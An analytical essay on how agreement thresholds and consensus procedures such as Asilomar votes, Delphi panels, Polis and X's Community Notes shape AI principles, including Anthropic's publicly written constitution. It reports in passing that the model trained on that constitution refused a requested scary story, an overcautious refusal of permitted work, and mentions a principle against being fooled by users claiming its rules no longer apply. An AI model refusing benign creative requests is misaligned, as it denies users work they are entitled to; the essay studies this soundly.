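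Other principles on the list, which LegiScan reproduces in the text of a legislative resolution, are more specific. One is that an autonomous system involved in court decisions should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. Another is that AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves repeatedly should be subject to strict safety and control measures. Both went beyond what most countries' laws required in 2017, so the 90% threshold did not limit the list to the status quo.

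The privacy principle gives people a right to access, manage and control the data they generate. How far this departs from the status quo depends on where the reader lives. The European Union had adopted a law with similar rights the year before, while the United States had no general federal law of that kind. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, point out that the principle covers data people generate but not data that others collect about them. They also criticise the list for avoiding basic questions, such as what AI is, what counts as a risk or a benefit, and for whom. They blame much of this on an invitation-only process that let technical experts and industry set the agenda.

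A principle can be left out because the organisers did not invite anyone who would propose it, and no change to the voting threshold would fix that. SSEC's *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* is by Bill Hibbard, a researcher whom the organisers did not invite. Hibbard co-wrote a 2016 article arguing that developers should disclose what advanced AI systems are for and how they work. The Asilomar principles on transparency cover only systems that cause harm and systems used in courts. If the organisers had invited Hibbard or a co-author, one of them could have proposed a broader principle, although it would still have needed 90% support.

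### Asilomar without a published vote

In April 2026, another conference at Asilomar produced seven principles on AI in nuclear and biological security. More than 100 experts discussed the subject, but the conference's secretariat adopted the text. In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) report no vote or agreement threshold.

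The 2026 text contains firmer rules than the 2017 one, which said that countries should avoid an arms race. Under the newer text, AI systems "must not initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons", and civilian and military authorities must be able to audit both the data and the logic of any AI system that supports nuclear decisions.

Part of it was already official policy, however. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A more original sentence says that governments should deploy new surveillance and nuclear command systems only when someone has shown that they reduce the risk of nuclear use. A military that deployed a faster system with no effect on that risk would not comply.

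The principles are weaker on AI companies. Under them, developers should assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as risks increase. A company could satisfy this with a private assessment by its own staff, since the wording does not require an outside laboratory or publication. This wording is hardly more demanding than "appropriate testing", even though the secretariat did not need 90% of the experts to approve it.

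The two Asilomar texts differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of their procedures. The 2026 conference had a narrower subject, nuclear and biological weapons, so it could be specific about command systems, and its participants knew far more about what AI could do than anyone did in 2017. A drawback of the newer procedure is that readers don't know whether most of the experts agreed with the secretariat, whereas the 2017 list included only principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

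### Red lines in the European Union's guidelines

The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published ethics guidelines in April 2019. Metzinger (2019), a philosopher in the group, presented slides at the European Parliament shortly before publication. According to the slides, 23 of the 52 members came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. The slides include a timetable in which the goal of two meetings was "consensus in principle" on the draft chapters, but they contain no percentage threshold.

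Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines* that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to define uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Metzinger and Bergmann held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. According to Metzinger, many industry members then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines". Neither that term nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version.

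The guidelines still discuss some of the subjects, including citizen scoring and autonomous weapons, as "critical concerns", and they tell developers to weigh conflicting principles and document the trade-offs. The final text has more on such conflicts than the December 2018 draft did, according to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. A government that scores its citizens could say it had weighed the concern and decided to continue. Metzinger objected in his slides that some situations have no ethically acceptable trade-off.

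In an op-ed extracted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group left out, is also disappointed.

Ursula Pachl, who represented a European consumer organisation in the group, supported Metzinger's account and said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this to Klöver and Fanta. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she praised the guidelines as the work of a very diverse group but did not address Pachl's claim. The public account of why the red lines were removed therefore comes mostly from people who wanted to keep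 them.

The group also removed a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or escape human control, but this time the pressure came from academics rather than industry. According to Klöver and Fanta, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. Only a footnote remains, which states that some members considered such risks possible and that "many others consider this unrealistic". Two members could exert this much pressure because the group wanted a text that everyone would support.

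A lower threshold might not have saved the red lines. Klöver and Fanta count 26 industry representatives, half of the group, when they include lobbying associations. If all 26 had voted against the red lines and everyone else had voted for them, the proposal would have failed even under simple majority rule. If Bergmann alone among them had supported the red lines he helped to write, they would have passed 27 to 25. An 80% threshold would have required 42 votes, including at least 16 from industry representatives.

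The same group accepted a prohibition within three months. In *EU High Level Expert Group on AI launches policy recommendations*, Hasselbalch describes the group's second document, published in June 2019. In it, the group told lawmakers to ban the mass scoring of individuals by AI. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting it, so the strongest critics and defenders of industry could evidently agree on at least one ban. The group wrote the guidelines for companies to follow and the recommendations for governments to use in deciding what to regulate. Companies may find it easier to support a ban on something that mainly governments do.

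After the guidelines appeared, Access Now, a digital rights group, urged the Commission to set red lines. The EU's AI Act later banned some forms of social scoring and restricted police use of live facial recognition. The European Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. That 85% support would meet most supermajority thresholds. But members voted on the whole law, so some may have accepted a ban they disliked for the sake of the rest.

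Even without the red lines, parts of the document were specific. Klöver and Fanta called the guidelines "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier voluntary codes. For example, developers should assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they build it, and people should be able to demand an explanation when a system has a major effect on their lives. The group could agree more easily on procedures for developers than on products developers should never make.

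### Delphi studies on AI

Experts in Delphi studies have less opportunity to threaten to walk out, because they answer separately and anonymously. But the results depend heavily on the question. SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI and big data, asked experts which ethical problems were most pressing and which remedies deserved priority. Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) had hoped for some areas of general agreement on the answers but found no clear consensus, as they report in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*.

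In the first round, the researchers asked open questions and received 41 usable responses. They compiled 52 possible remedies from these responses and other research. In the second round, 26 experts rated each remedy from 1 to 5 for desirability, feasibility and probability. The 15 remedies with the highest average across the three ratings went into the final round, where 43 experts could each choose three for immediate action.

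Averaging the ratings favored the status quo. Suppose experts give a new law 5 for desirability, 3 for feasibility and 2 for probability, and an existing code of conduct 3, 5 and 5. The law averages 3.3 and the code 4.3, although the experts want the law more. Stahl and colleagues found that probability exceeded desirability for familiar measures such as ethical codes and expert groups. In *Delphi Study Report*, Santiago, Stahl and colleagues (2020) note that European regulation was the most discussed remedy in the first round. Yet none of the 18 regulatory measures reached the final 15, even though no agreement threshold had removed them.

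The final question also made consensus harder to reach. If each expert picks three measures, the shares of experts choosing each measure add up to at most 300%. Four measures with 80% support would need 320%, so no more than three could pass an 80% threshold. If experts rated each measure separately, all 15 could pass. A group that has to set priorities will look more divided than one that can approve everything, even if both groups hold the same opinions.

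The most popular choices were methods for testing AI systems, guidelines and toolkits for developers, and dialogue with affected groups, but the experts still disagreed about the details. Those who chose testing assigned the job to "global experts", "Europe", "industries" and an "AI coalition". A principle calling for systematic testing might have passed a vote easily if it had left out who should do the testing. The SHERPA project recommended stronger EU regulation and a new EU agency for AI, based on its other research rather than the panel's ranking.

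Nichol and colleagues addressed the much narrower question of how to run ethical trials of medical AI that works without a specialist present. Their panel split almost evenly on three statements about whether evaluating AI differs from evaluating other medical interventions. In the final meeting, panellists still disagreed about how large the differences were and whether they warranted changes to the ethical framework. They nevertheless supported practical recommendations for trials.

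One unusually precise recommendation is that researchers should decide before a trial which groups of patients they will compare, and how large a difference in the AI's performance between groups would require them to modify the system, monitor it or not deploy it. A team can still choose a generous limit, but it has to do so before seeing the results. The recommendation fits Sunstein's account of how people who disagree about theory can agree on particulars. Panellists who think AI is new and those who think it raises old problems can both want this comparison.

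The wording became softer elsewhere. At least 80% of the survey respondents had agreed that somebody must invest in understanding existing health inequities before regulators approve an AI tool for different populations. The corresponding recommendation is only that researchers identify barriers and describe how to reduce them before widespread use. The panel had split on whether to break down an AI tool's cost-effectiveness by population. The final recommendation is that trials should "take into account" possible shifts in cost, which is much easier to accept. The researchers wrote the recommendations from the meeting's discussion and report no separate vote on them, so the 80% threshold did not directly cause either change.

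In *Principles for Responsible AI in Health Professions Education, Research, and Care*, Sonnenberg, Wiljer and colleagues asked more broadly how health workers, teachers and students should use AI. In their first survey, 58 of 61 statements met a rule requiring at least 70% high ratings and fewer than 15% low ones. The researchers still revised every line in response to comments. In the second survey, all ten resulting principles passed the 70% threshold.

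They also published successive versions of one principle, which is rare. An early version described handling information with care as "a personal responsibility". Under the version revised after focus groups, professionals were to keep up their knowledge of AI and were responsible for refining the performance of AI tools. The final version makes responsible use "both an individual and collective duty", to which individuals, teams and institutions all contribute by setting expectations, developing policies and reviewing resources.

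The final version is fairer in one respect, since a nurse usually cannot refine a hospital's AI system, but it is less clear about who must act. If nobody reviews a faulty system, the nurse can blame the hospital, and the hospital can blame the nurse's department. The researchers say comments led them to strengthen accountability, and the principle does now mention institutions. They also acknowledge that agreement in their study may reflect "convergence on least-objectionable wording".

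The threshold can't have forced most of this rewording, because 95% of the statements had already passed. The researchers were trying to satisfy people who had commented, including many whose votes they didn't need. Rewording also added content. For instance, participants' concerns about energy use led to a principle on sustainability. Another principle, "Work within the law", is almost pure status-quo wording.

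The second survey was also likely to find support for the framework, because people who thought the project was too vague to be useful had little reason to return. Only 120 of the 242 people who started the first survey finished it, and the researchers invited 103 people to the second because they had expressed interest. Of the 75 who completed the second survey, 96% agreed that the framework set out clear professional expectations.

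### Principles that needed nobody else's agreement

If strict thresholds were the main reason AI principles are vague, companies' own principles should be clearer, because only their lawyers and managers have to agree to them.

Reviews of AI guidelines provide only a rough test of how consensus procedures affect AI principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena collected 84 documents with very different origins, including 19 from companies. The documents converged on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But no principle appeared in every document, and the documents differed about what the principles meant, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. The review did not compare the vagueness of company documents with that of texts adopted by vote. The review by Khan and colleagues cannot provide this comparison because it excluded company documents.

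Individual companies' principles are more informative. Microsoft's principles say that AI systems should treat all people fairly, which almost nobody would dispute. Google's 2018 principles promised to test AI technologies in constrained environments "in appropriate cases". This phrase is very close to the wording that suited the imaginary committee of eleven, although Google had no outside committee to satisfy.

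The table compares what four texts ask for on testing.

| Text | Who had to agree | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | At least 90% of participants | Systems that are safe, and verifiably so "where applicable and feasible" |
| Google's AI principles, 2018 | Google | Tests "in appropriate cases" |
| Asilomar principles, 2026 | The conference secretariat | An assessment of new capabilities before release |
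| Recommendations in Nichol and colleagues, 2026 | 80% for survey statements, then a group discussion | Comparisons between patient groups, with the difference that would require action set in advance |

Nichol and colleagues' panel used an 80% threshold and produced the most specific of the four texts, while Google, a single company, produced one of the vaguest. Four texts are too few to measure the effect of thresholds, but they show that principles can be specific with a strict threshold and vague without one. Scope seems to matter more, since the panel wrote for researchers planning one kind of trial, while Google wrote for everything from photo search to medical AI.

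Comparing the Asilomar principles with company texts cannot show whether the 90% threshold made the principles vaguer, because a company may choose vague wording for a different reason, to keep its options open. A conference may choose vague wording to keep its members together, and dropping the threshold would remove only that reason.

A company can write or remove its own red lines without anyone else's agreement. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, which was more specific than the Asilomar principle on weapons. It deleted that promise in February 2025. If the deletion had required approval from 90% of a group like the one at Asilomar, slightly more than a tenth of its members could have blocked it.

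## Public input filtered by agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, can rewrite their AI principles alone, but both have asked the public for better ones. Participants usually vote on each other's statements, whose wording is fixed, so nobody can weaken a sentence to win over an opponent. Vague statements may still win more votes than specific ones, and disputed statements may still be dropped.

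### How Polis measures agreement

Many of these exercises use the online platform Polis. Participants answer "agree", "disagree" or "pass" to each statement but cannot reply to it, as the platform's developers explain in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021).

Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, counting "agree" as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. Most people see only some of the statements, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It excludes anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. A statistical method called principal components analysis then reduces each row to a point on a two-dimensional map, placing people who vote alike close together. Polis divides the map into two to five opinion groups, using the number that separates them best. The groups depend only on votes, not on participants'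 age, party or other traits.

Polis calculates a score called group-aware consensus to find statements that appeal to every group. For each group, it estimates the probability that a member would agree with a statement by adding one to the group's "agree" votes, adding two to its total votes, and dividing the first number by the second. These additions keep the estimate close to 50% when a statement has very few votes. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together.

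| Agreement in group 1 | Agreement in group 2 | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.90 |
| 85% | 85% | 0.72 |
| 100% | 72% | 0.72 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.48 |

If the two groups are the same size, a statement with 95% support in one and 50% in the other has 72.5% support overall. It would pass a 70% threshold, but its group-aware score is low because half of one group did not agree. Small and colleagues present the score as protection against the tyranny of the majority.

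Like a simple percentage threshold, the score does not distinguish a split from lukewarm support, because passing lowers it as much as disagreeing does.

The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 85% support in every group scores 0.72 if Polis finds two groups, but only 0.44 if it finds five. To reach 0.72 with five groups, it would need about 94% support in each. An organiser who sets a minimum score in advance therefore doesn't know how much support a statement will need in each group.

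Polis is also more likely to show people new statements, statements that help place people on the map, and statements that many people have already supported. Other things being equal, doubling a statement's share of "agree" votes quadruples its weight when Polis chooses what to show next. Unpopular statements therefore tend to collect fewer votes, which makes their scores less certain.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

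Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that an AI model uses to judge which of two responses is better. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis to write a constitution with members of the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise and its results.

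A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because people in earlier trials had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Huang and colleagues assumed this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT have never discussed it with their family, so the sample probably represents interested Americans better than Americans in general.

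The researchers supplied 21 example statements to show participants what a useful rule looked like. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or technically infeasible, leaving 275. This step also removed some policy proposals. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* gives the example of a proposal to restrict people with criminal records from using AI. The moderators had a reason to remove it, since a principle about how a chatbot should answer questions cannot restrict who uses AI, but the agreement threshold played no part in its removal.

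The researchers chose public statements to match the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, without setting a required level of agreement. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted a similar length because they knew their training method worked with it. The effective cut-off was a group-aware score of 0.723. If Anthropic's constitution had contained 120 ideas, the cut-off would have been lower, and the public would have appeared to agree on more.

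Polis found two opinion groups, so a statement needed slightly more than 85% support in each, or higher support in one to make up for lower support in the other. The median score was 0.70, so over half of the 275 statements missed the cut-off.

Before the researchers removed invalid participants, the larger group had 708 members and the smaller had 386. If all of them had voted on one statement and everyone in the larger group had agreed, 107 members of the smaller group could have blocked it by disagreeing or passing. That is just under 10% of all participants, about the share that could block a principle at Asilomar in 2017. If those 107 votes had been spread across both groups in proportion to their size, the statement would have scored 0.81 and passed. The rule therefore gives a minority more power when its members also vote alike on other questions.

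In practice, far fewer people voted on each statement. Even if all 38,252 votes had gone to the 275 remaining statements, the average would have been 139 votes per statement, with roughly 49 from the smaller group. An estimate of 85% from 49 votes has a standard error of about five percentage points. If the smaller group's measured support falls from 85% to 80%, the score falls from 0.72 to 0.68. Chance therefore probably determined whether some statements near the cut-off passed.

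### What passed and what failed

After merging similar statements, the researchers had 75 principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists them alongside the company's own 58.

Filtering public input by agreement did not obviously produce vaguer principles than Anthropic wrote on its own. Both sets mix vague principles with specific ones. Some of the public principles are extremely vague, including two under which the model should choose the response that "has the most good qualities" or is "most acceptable". Others are clear instructions, such as to ask for clarification when the model does not understand a question, and not to be fooled by a user who pretends that its rules no longer apply. Anthropic's constitution includes a preference for responses that are "more ethical and moral", but also an instruction not to offer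 medical advice, with an exception for general questions about biology and medicine.

The evidence about what was left out is better. The researchers had tagged eight of their 21 example statements as potentially controversial. None of the eight appears in the public constitution, while nine of the other 13 do, either almost word for word or merged with similar statements. The eight concerned conspiracy theories, non-Western perspectives, marginalised communities, historical injustices, free speech, the common good, individual liberty and democracy. The public constitution does have a principle against spreading conspiracy theories, but it came from another statement.

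This comparison is useful because the tags reflected what the researchers expected to divide people, not how people voted. But it does not show how many of the eight would also have failed under simple majority rule. Huang and colleagues published the votes, so other researchers could check this.

Few participants in any group wanted AI to have emotions or become an ordained minister, and both ideas would still have been excluded under a slightly lower cut-off. But two opposing statements were excluded because the groups disagreed about them. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare.

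Under the public constitution, the model should both encourage the common good and respect human autonomy. Participants who disagree about whether a city should require vaccination during an epidemic can support both principles, because neither determines which should prevail. Like the committee of nine, the group avoided publishing a contradiction by leaving the hard question unanswered. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

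The researchers' examples also included the statement that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, which sharply divided the two groups. The constitution asks the model to be accessible to people with disabilities, to accept people of different races, religions and incomes, and to treat everyone equally well, but it does not say that marginalised communities should have priority. "Equally well" is also vague on the point in dispute, because some people think equal treatment requires extra help for disadvantaged groups and others think it rules out extra help.

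The filter can protect only minorities within the sample. All the participants lived in the United States, so people elsewhere could not form an opinion group and block anything. Anthropic's constitution has four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or poorer cultures, while the public constitution has none.

### How the trained model behaved

Anthropic trained two otherwise identical models, one with the public constitution and one with its own. Huang and colleagues then compared them.

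| Test | Model with public constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a broad knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Correct answers on school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, by human ratings (Elo score) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, by human ratings (Elo score) | 0 | 22 |

Elo scores predict how often raters will prefer one model to another. A 22-point gap means they would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely statistically significant, while Anthropic reported no significant difference.

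The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test that checks whether models rely on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The difference was especially large for disability, perhaps because of the accessibility principle. Anthropic described the overall improvement as clear but small.

The researchers replaced the whole constitution rather than changing only the cut-off, so these results don't show that filtering by agreement reduced bias. They could have isolated the filter's effect by training more models on public statements that scored above 0.5 or 0.9.

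The model with the public constitution also scored two to three percentage points lower on how closely its answers matched those of Americans in opinion surveys. This was true for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think the score fell because the model declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the principles on impartiality. The participants had disagreed about political values but agreed that AI should be balanced, and the model became more reluctant to discuss those values.

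It was more willing to answer factual questions that some people treat as controversial. It explained that the moon landings were real, while the other model said it had no view. It also refused to tell a very scary story about death, evidently because one principle favoured the response that is "least scary". Few people would vote against that principle in the abstract, but many would probably object if they had asked for a ghost story. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour so they can see what a principle does in practice.

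A vague principle still affects a model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes an Anthropic experiment with a single general principle, roughly that a model should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model behaved fairly well, but more specific principles gave the researchers better control over particular behaviour. A model interprets such a general principle using its training data, so people who vote for "good" behaviour may get an interpretation that none of them chose.

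### Recursive Public and the objection to consensus

Also in 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to influence AI. In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) found that most teams collected statements, held votes and looked for agreement. They question whether this produces useful principles. One team asked participants for the values behind their opinions, hoping to find values shared by the left and right. Moats and Ganguly point out that both American parties might accept "the wisdom of elders is important", but this would rarely help decide how a chatbot should answer.

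The Recursive Public team worried that too much emphasis on consensus would hide the range of people's opinions. About 1,000 people took part, according to *Recursive Public*, by Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute. Some of the questions they discussed were unlikely to produce wide agreement. One, which mySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024) reproduces, was whether AI should follow specific principles when human rights, local laws and cultural differences are at stake, as with LGBTQ and women's issues.

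The team collected votes through Polis, used language models to sort the statements by theme, and displayed them as a coloured map so that readers could see the range of subjects and opinions rather than only the most popular statements. vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic group, treats such statements as the starting point for in-person negotiations. Carl Miller, who worked on the project, wanted the process to move back and forth between general ideas and particular cases.

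A map of themes doesn't show how many people hold each view unless it includes the votes, and a company can't train a model on it as easily as on a list of principles. Moats and Ganguly concede the second point. But starting from the map makes a company decide what to do about disagreements that it might never learn about from a filtered list.

Polis can also display disagreement. The Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026), which had only 61 participants, arranges 20 statements on a line from consensus to divisive and keeps the divisive ones in the published report. At the consensus end, 97% of voters agreed that people should always be able to reach a real person when using government services. Anthropic used the same software and also published its raw votes, so the two projects differ in what the organisers chose to put in the main document.

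Another option is to ask people to choose between values they support. Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, describes an assembly with OpenAI that used All Our Ideas, a website where participants compare two ideas at a time. A person who supports both honesty and harmlessness has to say which matters more. The results can show disagreements about priorities that would not appear in separate votes on each value.

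### What the companies did next

Anthropic kept its own constitution for Claude instead of adopting the public one. When it released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights. This principle was specific and had passed the consensus filter, but Anthropic's staff still decided which of the 75 to use. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts rather than by public vote. Unlike the list of 75 principles, it explains many of the reasons behind Claude's intended behaviour and discusses conflicts between values.

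OpenAI tried a different method in 2025, described in its post *Collective alignment*. It asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to rank alternative answers to sensitive questions, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The preferences mostly matched the document, and where they differed, OpenAI's staff adopted some of the possible changes but not others. For example, the staff remained cautious about political messages tailored to individuals because of the risk of large-scale targeting.

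OpenAI's method doesn't drop an issue just because participants disagree. Staff could study the disagreement and decide, and the company released the participants' rankings so that outsiders could study them too. The disadvantage is that even a large majority of participants could only advise, whereas a consensus filter lets a fairly small group keep a principle out.

Both companies wanted rules for a model that everyone would use. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that people who disagree with the chosen principles must still live with them, even in private conversations with a chatbot. The Collective Intelligence Project has since developed a way around this, described in *Community Models*, that lets any group write a constitution for its own version of a model. Two communities that disagree about free speech could then each write a clear rule, instead of sharing a constitution that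 omits the subject. This would not help with questions that need one answer for everybody, such as whether any model should explain how to make a biological weapon.

### When a language model writes the statement

Participants in a Polis exercise normally write their own statements. Language models can also write statements for a group, and may do so with agreement as the explicit goal.

In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) compares the two approaches using a 2018 Polis exercise in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where residents suggested ways to improve the area. Several statements that won almost complete agreement were quite specific. Residents voted 612 to 29 for better traffic flow, especially on Scottsville Road, and 509 to 23 for officials to abstain from voting on projects to which they had connections. Both had about 96% support, excluding people who passed.

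The Polis team later asked Claude to write new statements that Bowling Green residents would be likely to support, as reported in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). One statement was "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". Others called for better planning and continued investment in public services. None of the statements named a road or included the residents' complaints about developers' influence and conflicts of interest.

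So near-unanimous agreement does not require vague wording. The residents wrote about problems they knew, which other people happened to share. Claude worked from a summary that had already lost many of the details, and its instructions were to write something agreeable. The developers did not put Claude's statements to a vote, so there is no evidence that the vaguer wording would have won more support. Roads are also easier to agree on than how AI should treat political speech.

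Connor worries that such statements could create an "illusion of consensus", in which a group thinks it has agreed on something but cannot act on it. A Dutch civic association had a related complaint about ordinary Polis results. It stopped using the software after one trial because the popular statements had no substantive connection to each other. Its leader thought real consensus required people to talk in person.

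Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" lets participants criticise a draft before they decide. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in 2024. Members of each small group first wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule used these predictions to choose one. The members then critiqued that statement, and the system used their critiques to revise it.

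Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. These results don't support the idea that people preferred the machine's statements because they were obscure. But a clear statement can still be too vague to settle a disagreement. "The voting age should reflect young people's maturity" is easy to understand, yet supporters of voting at 16 and at 21 can both accept it.

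Tessler and colleagues examined what happened to minority views by converting opinions, critiques and group statements into numbers that represent their meaning, then measuring how similar they were. Successful statements incorporated dissenting views while still reflecting the majority's position. This is encouraging because a system that sought only the most votes could have ignored the minority.

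However, similarity of meaning does not show whether a critique changed the group's policy. Suppose most of a group wants to lower the voting age to 16, and a minority worries that teenagers know too little about politics. A revised statement could make the change conditional on better civics lessons, or it could just mention that some members had this worry. Both versions would resemble the minority's critique, but only the first gives the minority a condition it could hold a government to. The second does have the advantage of telling readers that the group disagreed.

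Participants' own opinions also tended to converge during the process. As with Delphi studies, this could reflect good arguments, pressure to agree, or both. Asking people to vote again a few weeks later, without seeing the group's statement, could show how much of the agreement lasted.

### Community Notes

The social network X applies a similar filter on a much larger scale. Volunteers write notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. One of the ten teams OpenAI funded used a version of this approach to evaluate guidelines for AI, according to Moats and Ganguly.

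X doesn't multiply groups' support as Polis does. At its core, the algorithm explains each rating as a sum:

> predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates viewpoints from patterns in the ratings. If people on one side like a note and people on the other side dislike it, the algorithm attributes the difference to viewpoint. The note's helpfulness score reflects the support that viewpoint does not explain. In the standard version, this score has to reach about 0.40 before X shows the note.

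Suppose 900 raters on the left all find a note helpful, but only 20 of 100 raters on the right do. The note has 92% support overall. A simplified version of the calculation gives the two sides equal weight, so support is 60%, the average of 100% and 20%. If the baseline for all notes is 30%, subtracting it leaves a score of 0.30, and X does not show the note. A note that 80% of each side found helpful would have less support overall, but it would score 0.50 and appear.

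In 2025 the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research organisation, analysed about 1.7 million notes and found that more than 90% had never appeared on X. Disagreement is only one reason, as many notes get too few ratings, and some are wrong, badly written or about posts that need no correction.

Contested subjects seem to fare worse. Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti (2025) studied 1.9 million notes and compared the algorithm's estimates with political divisions in 13 countries. They found that the algorithm identified each country's main division well, but the system "fails by design" to moderate the most polarising content. Political opponents rarely agree on contested subjects, so corrections to posts about them are less likely to win support from both sides.

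In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. On 209 of them, or 74%, X did not show the accurate note to all users, which suggests that the filter often withholds good information along with bad. The 74% isn't comparable with the overall figure of 90%, because the group counted posts rather than notes and included only posts that had an accurate note.

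A note that passes the filter is harder to dismiss as one side's propaganda. X publishes the notes and ratings as data, so researchers can study what the filter removes. But someone who sees a misleading post without a note can't tell whether nobody wrote a correction or hundreds of people read one and split along political lines.

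## Procedures that keep disagreement visible

Suppose a panel of 15 rates two draft principles from 1 (strongly against) to 9 (strongly in favour). Statement A would require companies to publish the results of all their safety tests, and statement B would require them to train their staff in AI ethics.

| Statement | Ratings of 1–3 | Ratings of 4–6 | Ratings of 7–9 | With a 70% threshold | With the RAND/UCLA method |
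|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: publish all test results | 5 | 0 | 10 | Fails (67%) | Disagreement |
| B: train staff in ethics | 0 | 7 | 8 | Fails (53%) | Accepted |

If ratings of 7 to 9 count as support, a 70% threshold removes both statements. Readers of the final list can't tell that a third of the panel opposed A and nobody opposed B. Publishing the averages would hardly help. A would average 6.0 if its supporters all chose 8 and its opponents all chose 2, and B would average 6.1 if its supporters chose 7 and everyone else chose 5.

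### The RAND/UCLA method

Medical researchers developed the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method to decide which patients should have a particular operation or test. Panellists rate each case alone, meet to discuss the ratings and then rate again, but they don't have to agree. The organisers look at the median rating and at how many people chose each end of the scale. On a panel of 14 to 16, disagreement means at least five ratings of 1 to 3 and at least five of 7 to 9, according to *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives*. *Definitions of measurement of agreement for different panel sizes* gives lower thresholds for smaller panels, with three ratings at each end for a panel of eight to ten and four for a panel of 11 to 13.

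Statement A meets this definition of disagreement. Statement B passes because its median is at least 7 and nobody rated it below 4. But the panel didn't agree on B in the strict sense, because seven ratings fall outside the third of the scale that contains the median, and strict agreement allows at most four.

The RAND/UCLA method gives less power to people with mild doubts than a 70% threshold does. On a panel of 15 with a 70% threshold, five panellists can block a statement by rating it 6, just as they could by rating it 1. Under the RAND/UCLA rule, five ratings of 6 would not stop a statement that the other ten supported.

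But B only just passes. If one supporter changed a 7 to a 6, the median would fall to 6 and B would become "uncertain". A has the same label, because "uncertain" covers both middling medians and disagreement. A reader who saw only the labels would be no better off than with the 70% threshold, so organisers need to publish the ratings too.

The method also uses unusually specific questions. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, by Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, reproduces a form about chest pain caused by heart disease. For patients with severe pain despite the best drug treatment, panellists rate two procedures separately according to which arteries are diseased and how well the heart pumps. A panel on AI could similarly rate the duty to publish separately for tests of accuracy, racial bias, hacking ability and help with biological weapons. It might agree on the first three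 and split on the last, which would be much more useful than agreeing on "suitable openness". The drawback is a long questionnaire, because every extra distinction multiplies the number of cases.

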